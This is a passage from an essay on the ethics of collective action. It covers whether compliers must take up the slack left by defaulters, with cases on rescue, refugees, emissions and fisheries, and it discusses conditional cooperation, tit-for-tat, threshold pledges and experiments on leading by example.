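Few people can accept that the tenth adult may save one child and go home. Miller avoids the worst of this result by saying she has a humanitarian obligation to save the rest. Murphy's position is less clear. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read him as allowing that his principle may not apply in some special emergencies, although it applies to repeated ones. But Schwenkenbecher cites a passage in which Murphy says that if two children are drowning and one of two rescuers refuses to help, the willing rescuer has no duty to save the second child. He says our horror at someone who would let that child drown is a reaction more to an "appalling character" than to a terribly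 wrong act.

This explanation is not very convincing. Such a person's character seems appalling because he could so easily have acted. An exception for single emergencies also has difficulties. If a child falls into the same pond every week, it is unclear when the emergencies become a series, and the child who falls in during the twentieth week needs help as badly as the first.

Moen (2022), in *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role*, instead treats fairness as a limit that serious need can override. In a case from Elizabeth Ashford, two boats each carry enough life jackets for a whole group of struggling swimmers, and one boat leaves without helping anyone. Moen thinks the other crew must give everyone a jacket because the burden is small, but that fairness should prevail when the burdens and benefits are closer to even. Fairness also affects blame. Even if the law enforced the duty to rescue,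 a crew that saved half the swimmers and then stopped might deserve a lighter penalty than the crew that left at once.

Stemplowska likewise defends taking up the slack only in cases of dire need. She doubts that lecturers must mark the exams their colleagues neglect, or that parents must do other parents' share of tidying up after a school event. Compliers must therefore do a defaulter's share only if the undone work matters enough to the people the scheme serves.

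### Burden dumping

Cohen, Murphy and Miller object that it is unfair for a moral principle to require compliers to do more than their fair share. Finley agrees that the extra work is unfair, but he blames the defaulters rather than the principle and calls their conduct "burden dumping". Suppose one of two rescuers does nothing and the other barely manages to save both children. The idle rescuer has wronged both the child he should have saved, even though she survived, and the rescuer who did his work.

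The charge is harder to prove when several people default. Suppose six children are drowning, and each of three adults can save two easily but no more than three. One adult saves three, while Smith and Jones save none. Jones denies having dumped any burden on the rescuer. If she had helped while Smith still refused, she and the rescuer would have saved three children each, so the rescuer would have done no less. Smith can say the same about Jones. Yet if Smith and Jones had both helped, the rescuer would have needed to save only two.

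Finley answers with a case in which a poisoned man needs an antidote made from two ingredients. Jones offers hers, Smith refuses to give up his, and the man dies. Only Smith is to blame. If neither had offered, both would have been to blame, although neither could have saved the man alone. Finley therefore judges people by whether they were willing to do what the situation called for. A person shares in dumping a burden if her culpable unwillingness, together with similar failures by others, is enough to push compliers above their fair share. On this account, a defaulter is not excused because someone else also defaulted.

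Finley leaves open how much slack a complier must take up. He reports that Keith Horton thinks unfairness counts more strongly against the duty as the slack grows, so a complier might be allowed to stop before the burden alone would justify stopping. Finley is inclined to agree with Karnein that this unfairness does not reduce the duty at all and should count only in deciding what defaulters owe compliers afterwards.

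Finley also applies his account to rescues at sea. In 2013 a boat carrying about five hundred migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than three hundred of them died. Italy sent its navy to search for others in distress, found the cost too high and asked the rest of the European Union to help. Suppose France and Spain both refuse, and help from only one of them would leave Italy with just as much to do. On Finley's account, Italy still has a complaint against each. France could meet the complaint against it by joining an equally good rescue scheme run by Bulgaria, even though this would not reduce Italy's work. This is because Italy's complaint is that France has not done its part of the whole task, and France may choose where to do that part.

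### Stepping in for polluters

States face a similar choice over emissions. In *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, Hohl and Roser (2011) argue that willing states have a *pro tanto* reason (one that other considerations could outweigh) to make up for other states' failure to cut emissions, because dangerous climate change violates human rights. They defend this view against the objections that doing so is unfair and ineffective.

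Schwenkenbecher reports that Hohl and Roser consider two complaints that it is unfair for a state to do more than its fair share. The first is that the state would fall behind its rivals. They reject this because a state that does only its fair share also falls behind those that do nothing, so the complaint would justify defecting whenever anyone else did. A more plausible complaint is that the state would bear costs it would have avoided if everyone had met their responsibilities. Even so, they think at least some countries have the capacity to do more than their share.

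When Schwenkenbecher wrote in 2013, the United Nations Environment Programme expected emissions in 2020 to be 8 to 13 billion tonnes too high for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Schwenkenbecher argues that capable states had to help close this gap because leaving it open would be a grave and probably irreversible injustice to future people. A state that delays its cuts cannot undo all the damage the delay causes, whereas a club member who misses payments can pay the arrears later. States that did more could recover some of the cost later, for example by cutting more slowly or by receiving compensation from those that did less.

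Schwenkenbecher also argues that Murphy's principle does not cover emissions, because the principle concerns beneficence and emitting harms people. This argument supports a state's duty to make its own fair cuts better than it supports a duty to go further. If some level of emissions is fair, a state that has reached it seems to have stopped doing wrongful harm. When it pays for cuts that another state should have made, it prevents harm by that other state, which again looks like beneficence. The case for doing more then has to rest on the urgency of the need and the state's ability to meet it.

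### Refugees, and whether force is allowed

Governments also differ greatly in how many refugees they take in. In 2017, according to the United Nations figures that Stemplowska cites, developing regions hosted 85 per cent of the refugees under the UN refugee agency's mandate. On Miller's view, a state that has taken its fair share has done all that justice requires. Owen replies that effective protection comes before fairness among the states that provide it. International law contains a similar priority, since it forbids a state from sending refugees back to danger even if that state has already taken its fair share.

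Matthias Hoesch proposes a compromise in which a state that has done its share must protect refugees who reach its border, but may try to prevent more from arriving. Stemplowska compares this to a lake divided into ten zones, with one rescuer in each and ten people drowning. One rescuer saves one person and then fences off his zone, although he knows that the other nine rescuers will save nobody. If he has to save everyone who reaches his zone, it seems perverse to let him avoid that duty by building a fence.

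There is also disagreement about whether anyone may enforce the duty to do more. Stemplowska imagines a state called Fair, which has taken its share of refugees, and one called Slacker, which has taken almost none. Slacker could admit more but would rather force Fair to do so. Hoesch and Owen hold that states like Fair may resist such pressure from international institutions, whose members include many slackers. Stemplowska holds that the duty is always enforceable, so if Slacker will not help, Fair owes it to the refugees not to resist. But Slacker still wrongs Fair, and owes it compensation both for not doing its share and for using coercion. Fair can be wronged even though it may not resist, because a person can have a right that she may not enforce. For example, if you could stop a thief from taking your car only by shooting a bystander in the leg, you would have to let him go, even though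 he would have wronged you.

However, Slacker gets what it wanted unless somebody holds it accountable, and states seldom have a court that can do so. Stemplowska admits that her argument offers no practical solution for states that refuse. Her argument does not support forcing Fair when anybody could force Slacker instead, since forcing Slacker would protect the refugees without the added unfairness.

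### The share that is still owed

Suppose that ten states each owe 10 units of emission cuts and could each cut up to 15 at reasonable cost. Five of them default. If compliers owe only their fair share, the other five must cut 10 each, for a total of 50. If they must also make up the shortfall, dividing the original 100 units equally would require 20 each, but they can reasonably bear only 15, so they owe 15 each, for a total of 75. The two views disagree only about each complier's extra 5 units. A state that objects to those 5 as unfair still owes the first 10 on either view, so its objection does not justify cutting nothing.

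In 2011 Henry Shue criticised the United States and other parties to the climate negotiations for refusing to do even their fair share. In a passage that Schwenkenbecher quotes, he accepts that a state might refuse to exceed its fair share until others have done theirs or agreed to, but he calls refusing to do even one's own share "an entirely different matter". Australia, for example, promised unconditionally to cut its emissions to 5 per cent below their 2000 level by 2020, and offered 25 per cent only if the world reached an ambitious agreement. Schwenkenbecher judges the unconditional promise to be far below Australia's fair share, so Australia could not defend it by saying that it was only refusing to do other countries' share.

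A party does not owe even its fair share if the sacrifice would do no good. Moen reports a further condition from Tamar Schapiro, who thinks a party's obligation weakens if defaulters use its compliance for their own ends, but not merely because their default makes its compliance less effective.

Someone who believes in reciprocity can still deny that a state owes even the first 10 units when others refuse to cut. Murphy and Miller don't support this view, because they assume that a complier already has a duty and ask how much more it must do. The believer in reciprocity has to show that others' refusal cancels that duty, which is hard when the cuts would protect outsiders like the village downstream from the workshops.

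## The view that you owe readiness to cooperate

A hundred farms can all follow the conditional rule and still end up with mounds instead of a levee, because each expects the others to raise mounds. On the last of the five views, following such a rule is not enough. A party may hold back while others refuse, but only if it would contribute if they were willing, and it has to tell them so. A farm need not work on a levee alone, but its neighbours' refusal does not excuse it if it would have stayed at home even with their help on offer.

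### Excuses that cancel each other out

Suppose an injured walker is lying on a hillside, and it takes two people to carry a stretcher. Two hikers are present, and neither wants to help. Each can truthfully say that the other is unwilling. If another person's unwillingness is always an excuse, both hikers are excused for leaving the walker there.

In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, Goodin (2012) adds a condition that blocks this result. Your own unwillingness never excuses you, and other people's unwillingness excuses you only if you would play your part if they played theirs. A willing hiker with an unwilling companion has an excuse. When both are unwilling, neither meets the condition, so both are at fault.

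"I will if you will" is too weak a form of willingness, because two hikers who both mean it keep their word whether they both lift the stretcher or both wait. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, reports Goodin's remedy, which is for each hiker to add "and I will also if you would do it if I did." Each then treats the other's conditional willingness as sufficient, and they pick up the stretcher.

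Believing, even reasonably, that the others will not act is also not enough to excuse doing nothing. Aas shows this with the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. Only the guards can remove him, no guard can do it alone, and they are watched too closely to plan anything together. Each guard thinks that his colleagues are decent men who would join in if they had a good chance, but he can't be sure, and a failed attempt would be horrible for whoever started it, so no guard has to strike first. Suppose that many of them would lose their nerve if an attempt began. All the guards have the same beliefs and all do nothing, but only those who would have joined in are blameless. Aas concludes that each member of such a group must either do his part, or be reasonably unsure that others will act and be prepared to act once he is sure enough.

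Goodin's excuse applies to joint ventures that need the others to take part. A workshop's settling tank cleans the water for the village downstream whether or not the other workshops install one, so readiness to cooperate is a poor substitute for installing a tank.

### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, reached a similar view through a problem in utilitarianism. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or not, and neither can influence the other. The numbers give the value of each outcome for the world as a whole.

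| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If Poof pushes, Whiff does best to push too. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff does best not to push, because 6 is better than 0. The same is true of Poof. So if neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did. According to act utilitarianism, a form of act consequentialism, neither has acted wrongly, although together they have produced 4 units less than if both had pushed.

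J. L. Mackie thought that two rational people of goodwill would both push. Regan agrees that they obviously should, but he denies that act utilitarianism explains why. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, then under the theory Whiff should not push either. The difficulty remains when the agents reason with probabilities. If Whiff thinks there is a chance *p* that Poof will push, pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing has one of 6(1 − *p*), so he should push only if *p* is above 37.5 per cent. If two well-meaning agents each think there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will push, neither will push.

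Regan argues that any theory that prescribes only acts will fail in some case of this kind. His own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, also prescribes an attitude and a way of deciding:

1. Hold yourself ready to do your part in the best plan for whoever turns out to be cooperating.
2. Find out who else is ready and understands the situation.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving or is likely to behave.
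4. Work out the best plan for the group that is ready, given what the rest are doing.
5. Do your part in that plan.

If Poof is ready to cooperate, the best plan is for both to push. If Poof is selfish and leaves his button alone, Whiff is the only one ready to cooperate, and his best plan is not to push. Regan quotes Colin Strang's remark that "the lone volunteer can only stand and wait" if launching a lifeboat takes two people.

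The fishery recovers if four of the five states restrain themselves. Under the procedure, if only three are ready to do so, they should go on fishing, because their restraint would be wasted. If four are ready, they should restrain themselves even if the fifth keeps fishing. If all five are ready, the best plan is for four to restrain themselves and one to fish. They then have to agree on which one fishes, perhaps by drawing lots or taking turns.

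It is hard to find out who is ready to cooperate. Whiff can rely on Poof only if Poof is relying on Whiff, which depends on what Poof thinks Whiff believes about Poof, and so on without end. A well-meaning Poof will not push if he wrongly thinks Whiff is selfish. Regan answers that cooperators do not need infinitely many beliefs. They need good motives, an understanding of the situation and the knowledge that the others have both, as long as nobody has a false belief, at any level, about what the others believe.

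The goal in Regan's theory is the greatest total good, so a state in the basic fishery would have to restrain itself even if no other state were ready to cooperate, because lone restraint adds 2 units to the total. Anyone who thinks a state may give special weight to its own losses has to replace "the best plan" with something like "a fair plan that leaves every contributor better off".

### What you would have done

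Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, finds the fault in what people would have done if others had acted differently. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river, with 100 workers each. Waste from either factory is enough to kill the fish that 100 people downstream depend on. If both factories produce cleanly, all 300 people keep their livelihoods. If both pollute, only the 200 workers do. If only one produces cleanly, it goes out of business and the fish die anyway, so only the other factory's 100 workers keep their livelihoods. Ann and Ben each know that the other will pollute whatever happens.

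Pinkert accepts that Ann and Ben both act rightly in polluting, since cleaning up alone would put another 100 people out of work for nothing. But each would have polluted even if the other had stopped, which shows that they do not care properly about the people affected. He therefore holds that people must do what is best in the actual circumstances and must also be people who would do what is best whatever the others did. He regards the second as a requirement of virtue. If Ann would have produced cleanly had Ben done so, only Ben is at fault, although the same waste flows from both factories.

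According to Pinkert, this principle implies that someone is always at fault when people who know all the relevant facts fall short of the best they could do together. At least one of them, say Ann, did not do an act that was part of a best plan. If that act would have improved the outcome, she was wrong not to do it. If it would not have, that is because someone else would have failed to complete the plan, and that person lacks the right disposition.

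The argument fails when people must choose at the same time. If Ben unexpectedly produced cleanly, Ann would learn of it too late to respond. As long as each thinks there is at most a one in three chance that the other will produce cleanly, both are permitted to pollute. Pinkert argues that Regan's theory has the same limitation, because people find out who is ready to cooperate by talking, and if Ann and Ben can talk beforehand, they can simply agree to produce cleanly.

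This is the best reason for adding a duty to say that you are ready, though Pinkert stipulates the duty without arguing for it. He applies it to an arms dealer who could supply a warlord. The warlord will buy a fixed number of weapons at almost any price, so one dealer's withdrawal changes nothing. She could sign a contract not to sell to him if a certain number of other dealers sign too, but the simplest way to show that she is willing to cooperate is to stop selling now. Pinkert admits that this may lead to job losses and achieve nothing if the other dealers aren't interested.

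A party should probably also ask what the others intend. Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* describes caring about something as being disposed to notice what affects it and to spend effort and resources on it. By that standard, an owner who would gladly produce cleanly if a rival offered to, but has never raised the subject, may not care enough to be excused.

### Doubts about readiness

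Some philosophers think readiness is too little to ask. In *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, Woodard (2003) argues that you sometimes have a reason to play your part in a group's action even when too few others are willing to play theirs. Other considerations may outweigh this reason, and in Whiff's case they surely do, since pushing alone would destroy 6 units of value for a plan nobody else is following. Woodard's claim is easier to accept when little would be lost by acting alone.

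Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen have the opposite worry. As Campbell and Torpman (2024) summarise their argument in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, appealing to a cooperative attitude risks changing the subject. In the original puzzle, neither agent can influence the other. If one person's readiness persuades the other to cooperate, the case is different, and what matters is how much influence that person really has. Even then, a cooperative attitude may not be obligatory if it brings realistic burdens. The point about influence matters more for Whiff and Poof than for governments, which can nearly always talk. The point about burdens matters for governments too, because it can take years of diplomacy to find out who is willing.

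Readiness is also easy to fake. A government that is certain no treaty will be signed loses nothing by saying it would sign one. Others can tell whether it is sincere only by seeing how it responds to a real offer, or to a partner that broke an agreement and then resumes complying with it.

### Tit-for-tat

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. In each round, both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other 0. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won Axelrod's first two tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it had the highest total because so many other programs ended up cooperating with it.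 Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximiser, it does not rely on information about its partner's character.

Tit-for-tat's weakness is that it treats mistakes as real defections. Suppose two states both play tit-for-tat over their fishing grounds, and the second mistakes the first's research ships for trawlers. The next season, the second sends out extra boats. The first retaliates the season after, by which time the second has gone back to cooperating and sees a fresh offence. They take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points a season instead of 3. Another mistake may end the cycle or leave both defecting. If random mistakes keep happening, however rarely, each state cooperates only half the time in the long run and averages 2.25 points, the same as if both chose by tossing a coin.

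A variant called generous tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, always returns cooperation but forgives a defection with some probability *g*. If *g* is too high, partners will exploit it. With Axelrod's scores, a partner who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points by defecting but loses 3 in the next round if punished, which happens with probability 1 − *g*. The partner therefore comes out ahead on average if 2 is greater than 3(1 − *g*), so *g* should not exceed one third. When two players both forgive a third of the time, a single misreading leads to an average of two acts of retaliation before both cooperate again.

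Governments can also do something that the programs could not, which is to ask whether those ships were really trawlers.

### Defecting to bring others back

Defection can serve cooperation, as in tit-for-tat, where a party withholds its contribution for a time so that others have a reason to resume theirs. This is harder in a scheme with many members, because the punishment falls on everyone.

Suppose all five states in the basic fishery have agreed to restrain themselves, and one of them cheats. The cheat gets 4 and the others get 1 each. If one of the others retaliates by fishing freely, it raises its own gain from 1 to 3. The cheat drops from 4 to 3, and each of the three loyal states drops from 1 to 0. The retaliation hurts each loyal state as much as it hurts the cheat, and the retaliating state profits from it. From the outside, this looks just like a second state cheating. Punishing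 the cheat alone, for example by closing ports to its boats, would be better.

If all four suspend their restraint together, everyone gets 0. A cheat that gets 4 in one season and 0 in the next has the same total as if it had complied in both, so the suspension must last more than one season to make cheating a loss. During the suspension, each of the four states gets 1 unit less per season than if it had put up with the cheat. That loss can be worthwhile if it restores full cooperation, which gives each state 2 a season.

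Defection of this kind is defensible if it meets four conditions, which resemble the limits that international law places on countermeasures:

- The party announces it in advance and says what it is responding to and what would end it. Otherwise the others may take it for ordinary cheating and retaliate.
- It is proportionate. It should cost the cheat enough to make cheating unprofitable, and the party must count the harm to loyal members and outsiders against it.
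- It is reversible. A healthy stock can recover from a season of extra fishing, but one on the verge of collapse may not.
- It ends when the others return. A state that goes on fishing after the cheat has come back is now the one breaking the agreement.

Suspending restraint must also have some prospect of changing the cheat's behaviour. Otherwise it only adds to the damage.

### Defecting to gain strength

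A party may instead argue that it must defect now to be strong enough to shape a better arrangement later. There is reason to suspect this argument in fisheries, because governments often divide quotas according to past catches. A state that expands its fleet before negotiations can then claim a larger share.

Both kinds of party say they are defecting for the sake of cooperation, but they gain from it in different ways. A state that suspends its restraint to bring a cheat back into compliance gets what it wants by resuming restraint, whereas one that builds up its fleet gains by keeping the fleet or by getting a lot in return for agreeing to reduce it. Its rivals also have a reason to expand their fleets before the talks, so there may be fewer fish left to negotiate over.

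A party's actions often show whether it wants to restore cooperation or to gain strength. A government that means to restore cooperation can name its terms beforehand, and it will not add new ones after the others have met them. It will choose measures that it can easily undo, such as longer fishing seasons, over new trawlers that will last thirty years. It will support inspections of its own boats. The best evidence comes when the others make a fair offer, because a government that wanted only a fair deal will accept it. If the government says that an agreement must wait until it is stronger, and repeats this a few years later, it probably wants the strength for its own sake.

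Some parties do need strength to get a hearing. States with large fleets may ignore a state with three boats, however ready it is to cooperate. Such a state should be able to say which negotiations it wants to join, how much strength it needs to join them, and what it will give up once it has joined. Otherwise, a party could justify any amount of defection by pointing to talks that never take place.

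### Pledges that depend on others

Two devices let parties act on their readiness without risking exploitation. One is a matching pledge. Suppose each state in the basic fishery can keep up to ten boats in port, and each boat it holds back loses it 0.3 units and brings every state, itself included, 0.1 units. A state that holds back one boat alone ends up 0.2 units worse off. But if the other four have promised to match it, one boat in port becomes five, and the state receives 0.5 units for the 0.3 it gives up. It breaks even if two others match it and gains if three do. At least one party has to name a number, though, because if all five promise only to match the others, they can keep their promises by holding back none.

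The other device is an agreement that binds its members only once enough of them have signed. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states promise to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once the member states control a majority of electoral votes. Some AI companies have likewise made their pledges depend on what their competitors do.

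If a fishing treaty takes effect only when all five states have signed, a state that signs has no obligations under it if another refuses. A government therefore cannot justify refusing to sign by saying it fears being exploited by states that don't sign. It may still object that the terms are unfair or that it does not trust the others to comply, but it can then propose different terms or inspections. Offering such a treaty tests whether a government that blames others for its own failure to contribute would contribute if they did.

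Requiring every signature also lets a single state block the scheme. If four are enough, the state that stays out does better than the signatories, so each government may hope the others will sign without it. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested that an organiser could encourage people to sign by promising to pay the signatories if the threshold was not reached.

The last parties needed to reach a threshold can also demand concessions in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States declined to ratify it, the others could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry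 into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that November.

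## Whether acting first leads others to follow

A government that keeps its fishing boats in port before others have agreed to anything loses a season's catch, whereas one that signs a treaty with a ratification threshold gives up nothing until enough others have joined. The usual argument for accepting that loss is that other governments may follow. A party may then have a duty to hold back even if doing so achieves nothing directly, because it makes others more likely to join. On this argument, Johnson's herder would no longer have an excuse for not cutting back alone, since doing so would give him some chance of saving the pasture.

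### What an example has to achieve

Let *C* be the cost of going first, *G* the gain if the others join, and *p* the amount by which the example raises the chance that they will. Going first is worthwhile if

*pG* > *C*.

Here *p* is the amount by which one party's acting first raises the chance that the others join. If it raises that chance from 20 to 50 per cent, *p* is 30 percentage points. If the others would have joined anyway, *p* is zero. It can also be negative, because some parties do less once somebody else has volunteered.

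In the fishery example, stocks recover only if four of the five states restrain themselves. A state that holds back alone loses 3 units and helps no one. If its example brings in three others, it receives 5 units from the recovery, so it gains on average by going first only if *p* exceeds 60 per cent. For the five states together, recovery is worth 25 units and the three followers give up 9, which makes *G* 16. Going first is then worthwhile for the group if *p* exceeds 3/16, or about 19 per cent. If recovery also brings 25 units to outsiders, 7 or 8 per cent is enough. A government that counts everyone's gains should therefore sometimes go first even though it will probably fail, while one that counts only its own needs to be fairly confident that others will follow.

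These figures apply when everyone decides only once. Suppose instead that the state tries restraint for one season, and that success would bring it 2 units in each of the next ten seasons. It risks 3 units to gain 20, so even a selfish state should try if *p* is above 15 per cent. A short trial is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent sacrifice, provided that one season is long enough for the others to respond.

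### How an example could work

Other parties may be refusing to contribute because they overestimate how much restraint would harm them. If a government taxes carbon for ten years without losing its industries, its neighbours have better evidence than a forecast would give them. But they will also see if its factories close, and a rich country's success is weak evidence that a poor country would succeed.

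Acting first can also show that a party is sincere, because a cheat would not want to bear the loss. In the basic fishery, a state that restrains itself alone loses 2 units a season. Suppose the other four join after *m* seasons. A dishonest state could then send out its boats and gain 4 units before the others gave up, so it would come out ahead if *m* were 1 and break even if *m* were 2. If *m* were 3, it would have lost 6 units and could recover only 4. An honest state would also have lost 6, but it would gain 2 a season from then on and come out ahead if cooperation lasted more than three seasons. The others therefore have more reason to trust a state that has held back for several seasons than one that has just begun.

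Some parties are already willing and need only reassurance. Suppose one state will restrain itself once it sees one other do so, a second once it sees two, a third once it sees three, and a fourth once it sees four. None of them will go first. If a fifth state restrains itself unconditionally, all four follow in turn. But if the most willing of the four needs to see two others instead of one, none of them follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains of this kind in 1978. They make *p* hard to estimate, because two groups with almost the same attitudes can respond in opposite ways.

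Finally, setting an example may change what people think others expect of them. *Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) cites the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that a few people who always cooperate draw in those who cooperate only if others do, until still others join because they would be ashamed not to.

### When others rely on the volunteer

The economist Hal Varian showed in 1994 that contributions to a public good can be lower when people contribute in turn than when they contribute at the same time. Gächter and co-authors explain that the first person can give nothing and rely on the others to provide the good. In the fishery example, a government that convincingly announces that it will never restrain itself leaves the others to save the stock, and then collects 5 units without contributing.

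The same incentive makes setting a good example less effective. Sturm and Weimann (2004) calculated the effect in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, using a five-country version of Hoel's model. If all five countries are selfish and decide at the same time, one cuts its emissions by 30 units and the others by 47 each, for a total of 218. If the first country comes to value cuts more and raises its own to 40, the others each lower theirs to 46. This offsets four of the ten extra units, so the total rises only to 224. If the first country remains selfish but moves before the others, it cuts only about 18 units because it knows they will make up part of the difference. The total then falls from 218 to 211.

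Whether others can rely on a volunteer instead of contributing themselves depends on the kind of good. If the stock needs all five states to hold back, they cannot, so an example only has to remove doubt about whether the others will do so. In the basic fishery, where a state always does better by fishing, an example works only if the other states care about more than their own catch or expect their response to affect what happens later.

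### How many people cooperate conditionally

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports an experiment with 44 students in Zurich to find out how many people care in this way. The students played in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing. Each student filled in a table stating how much he or she would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. A die then selected one member of each group, and that member's table determined his or her actual contribution. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

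In one experiment, 22 of 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another six gave more as the others' contributions rose to about 10 tokens, then gave less as they rose further. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, later found similar proportions, with 55 per cent conditional cooperators and 23 per cent free riders.

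Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and only about 12 per cent of the entries in the group's tables were higher than the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues think this shortfall helps explain why contributions usually decline when people play repeatedly. If everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the last round, contributions that start at 10 tokens will fall to about 1 after ten rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter likewise attribute the decline to people wanting to contribute somewhat less than others do. A single good example may therefore start cooperation but be unable to sustain it.

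### Leaders in the laboratory

Many experimenters have since tested this by having one player contribute first, in view of the others. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, combined their results and found that a leader significantly increases contributions. On average, followers give about 79 per cent of what the leader gives, so leaders earn less than their followers, and few players are willing to lead. But leaders usually earn at least as much as the average player in a group without a leader.

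In a game like the one in Zurich, a leader loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed and gets back 0.4 for each token that a follower adds. The leader therefore gains if each of the three followers responds with more than half a token. The threshold is also one half in the basic fishery, where a state recovers its loss if two of the other four follow. The figure of 79 per cent is well above one half, but it overstates the leader's influence because followers would have contributed something without a leader.

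Weber and Murnighan studied players who contribute in every round, whatever the others do, looking first at other researchers' data. In 35 groups of four that played six rounds, 12 players always contributed. The other members of their groups contributed in 1.96 of the last four rounds on average, compared with 1.34 for players in groups without one. This does not show that the consistent players caused the difference, since it is also easier to keep contributing when the rest of the group does.

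In an experiment with 48 students, the researchers then placed a confederate, who secretly worked for them, in some randomly chosen groups. The confederate contributed in all 20 rounds. The other members of these groups contributed in an average of 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 6.95 in groups without a confederate. In the last five rounds, when there was little left to gain by encouraging others, the rates were 65 per cent with a confederate and 36 per cent without. The confederate lost 20 units net with each contribution and gained 40 from each extra contribution by someone else. Over those 16 rounds, the confederate thus gave up 320 units compared with never contributing, and got back about 306 if the control groups show what the others would otherwise have done.

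In a further experiment, with 69 participants, members of groups randomly assigned a confederate who contributed consistently gave in roughly 11.1 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 8.9 for members of control groups. Weber and Murnighan reported a much larger difference, about 11 rounds compared with 4, because they divided the groups by whether they had a consistent contributor. Such contributors had emerged by themselves in five of the nine control groups, and Weber and Murnighan counted those five together with the confederate groups. This left only the other four control groups, which were much less cooperative, as the baseline.

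The confederate's perceived status also affected how often others contributed. Participants contributed in 12.3 of the 16 rounds when they believed the consistent contributor was a doctoral student, and in 9.7 when they believed she was a part-time secretary. Nobody ranked the secretary as the most influential member. Participants in groups with a consistent contributor also reported stronger norms of cooperation, but they were asked after playing, so their own choices may have shaped their answers.

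Groups seem to respond better to an example than single opponents do. Weber and Murnighan review older experiments on the two-player prisoner's dilemma in which people exploited a partner who cooperated unconditionally, especially once they realised that nothing would provoke him. Two rival powers may be more like those two players than like a group of four. Gürerk and co-authors found that even in groups, rewards and punishments raised contributions more than an example did, and that adding an example to them brought no further improvement.

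### Experiments on cutting emissions alone

*Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (Van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000) used a game designed to resemble pollution. Nine groups of five students in Norway divided tokens between a clean project and a polluting one. Each token put into the clean project cost a player 0.2 units and spared each of the other four a loss of 0.1. A leader chose first in every round. Each group played one series of rounds in which the leader faced the same costs as everyone else, and another in which choosing the clean project cost the leader nothing.

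In one experiment, followers polluted less when their leaders did. The leader's costs probably mattered too, which suggests that followers were responding partly to fairness and not just copying. Leaders who had nothing to lose by not polluting should never have polluted if they expected to influence followers, but they behaved as though they had no influence. Sturm and Weimann note that the leaders' influence was too weak to make leading profitable.

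*The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* compared rounds with and without a leader in twelve groups of five. Followers invested 15 per cent less in pollution when a leader set a good example, and the groups earned significantly more. *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* reports that the same example has more effect when it costs the leader more. This supports the idea that paying a cost proves sincerity, and suggests that a government buying cheap emission permits abroad will impress others less than one making expensive cuts at home.

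Sturm and Weimann obtained the most discouraging result. They had 120 economics students play their five-country game for ten rounds, with a leader in 12 of the 24 groups. In the early rounds, most leaders made cuts close to the best level for the whole group, about 79 units, whereas a selfish leader would have cut 18. Few followers responded cooperatively, and the majority exploited both the leader and the cooperative followers.

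Before this experiment, the students attended an hour-long lesson that showed them the selfish solution and the incentive to deviate from the solution that was best for the group. During play, a program on their screens calculated their most profitable response. The lesson and the program may have encouraged them to be selfish. But governments have economists who can make the same calculations, so the result may be a better guide to climate negotiations than games whose players are still learning the rules.

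### Osgood's plan

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States use unilateral steps to slow the arms race. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. It was meant for rivals who distrust each other too much to negotiate, and its main rules were these:

- Announce each step in advance, and present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
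- Invite the other side to respond in kind, but do not make the step depend on its promise to do so.
- Carry out the step on schedule, in a way that the other side can check.
- Keep enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack throughout.
- Continue for some time even without a response, then take larger steps if the other side reciprocates.

Unlike tit-for-tat, GRIT allows several steps without a reply. Each step is small, so *C* is small, and repetition gives the other side time to conclude that the policy is not a trick. However, a rival that values its weapons can accept each concession and wait for the next, as the players who exploited a forgiving partner did. Osgood's answer was to keep the risk of later steps in proportion to the rival's response to earlier ones.

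President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed his speech, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed it and said that his country would stop producing strategic bombers. In August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of Osgood's idea and thought it largely succeeded. But the governments had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both sides. Kennedy's step may have helped them reach an agreement they already wanted.

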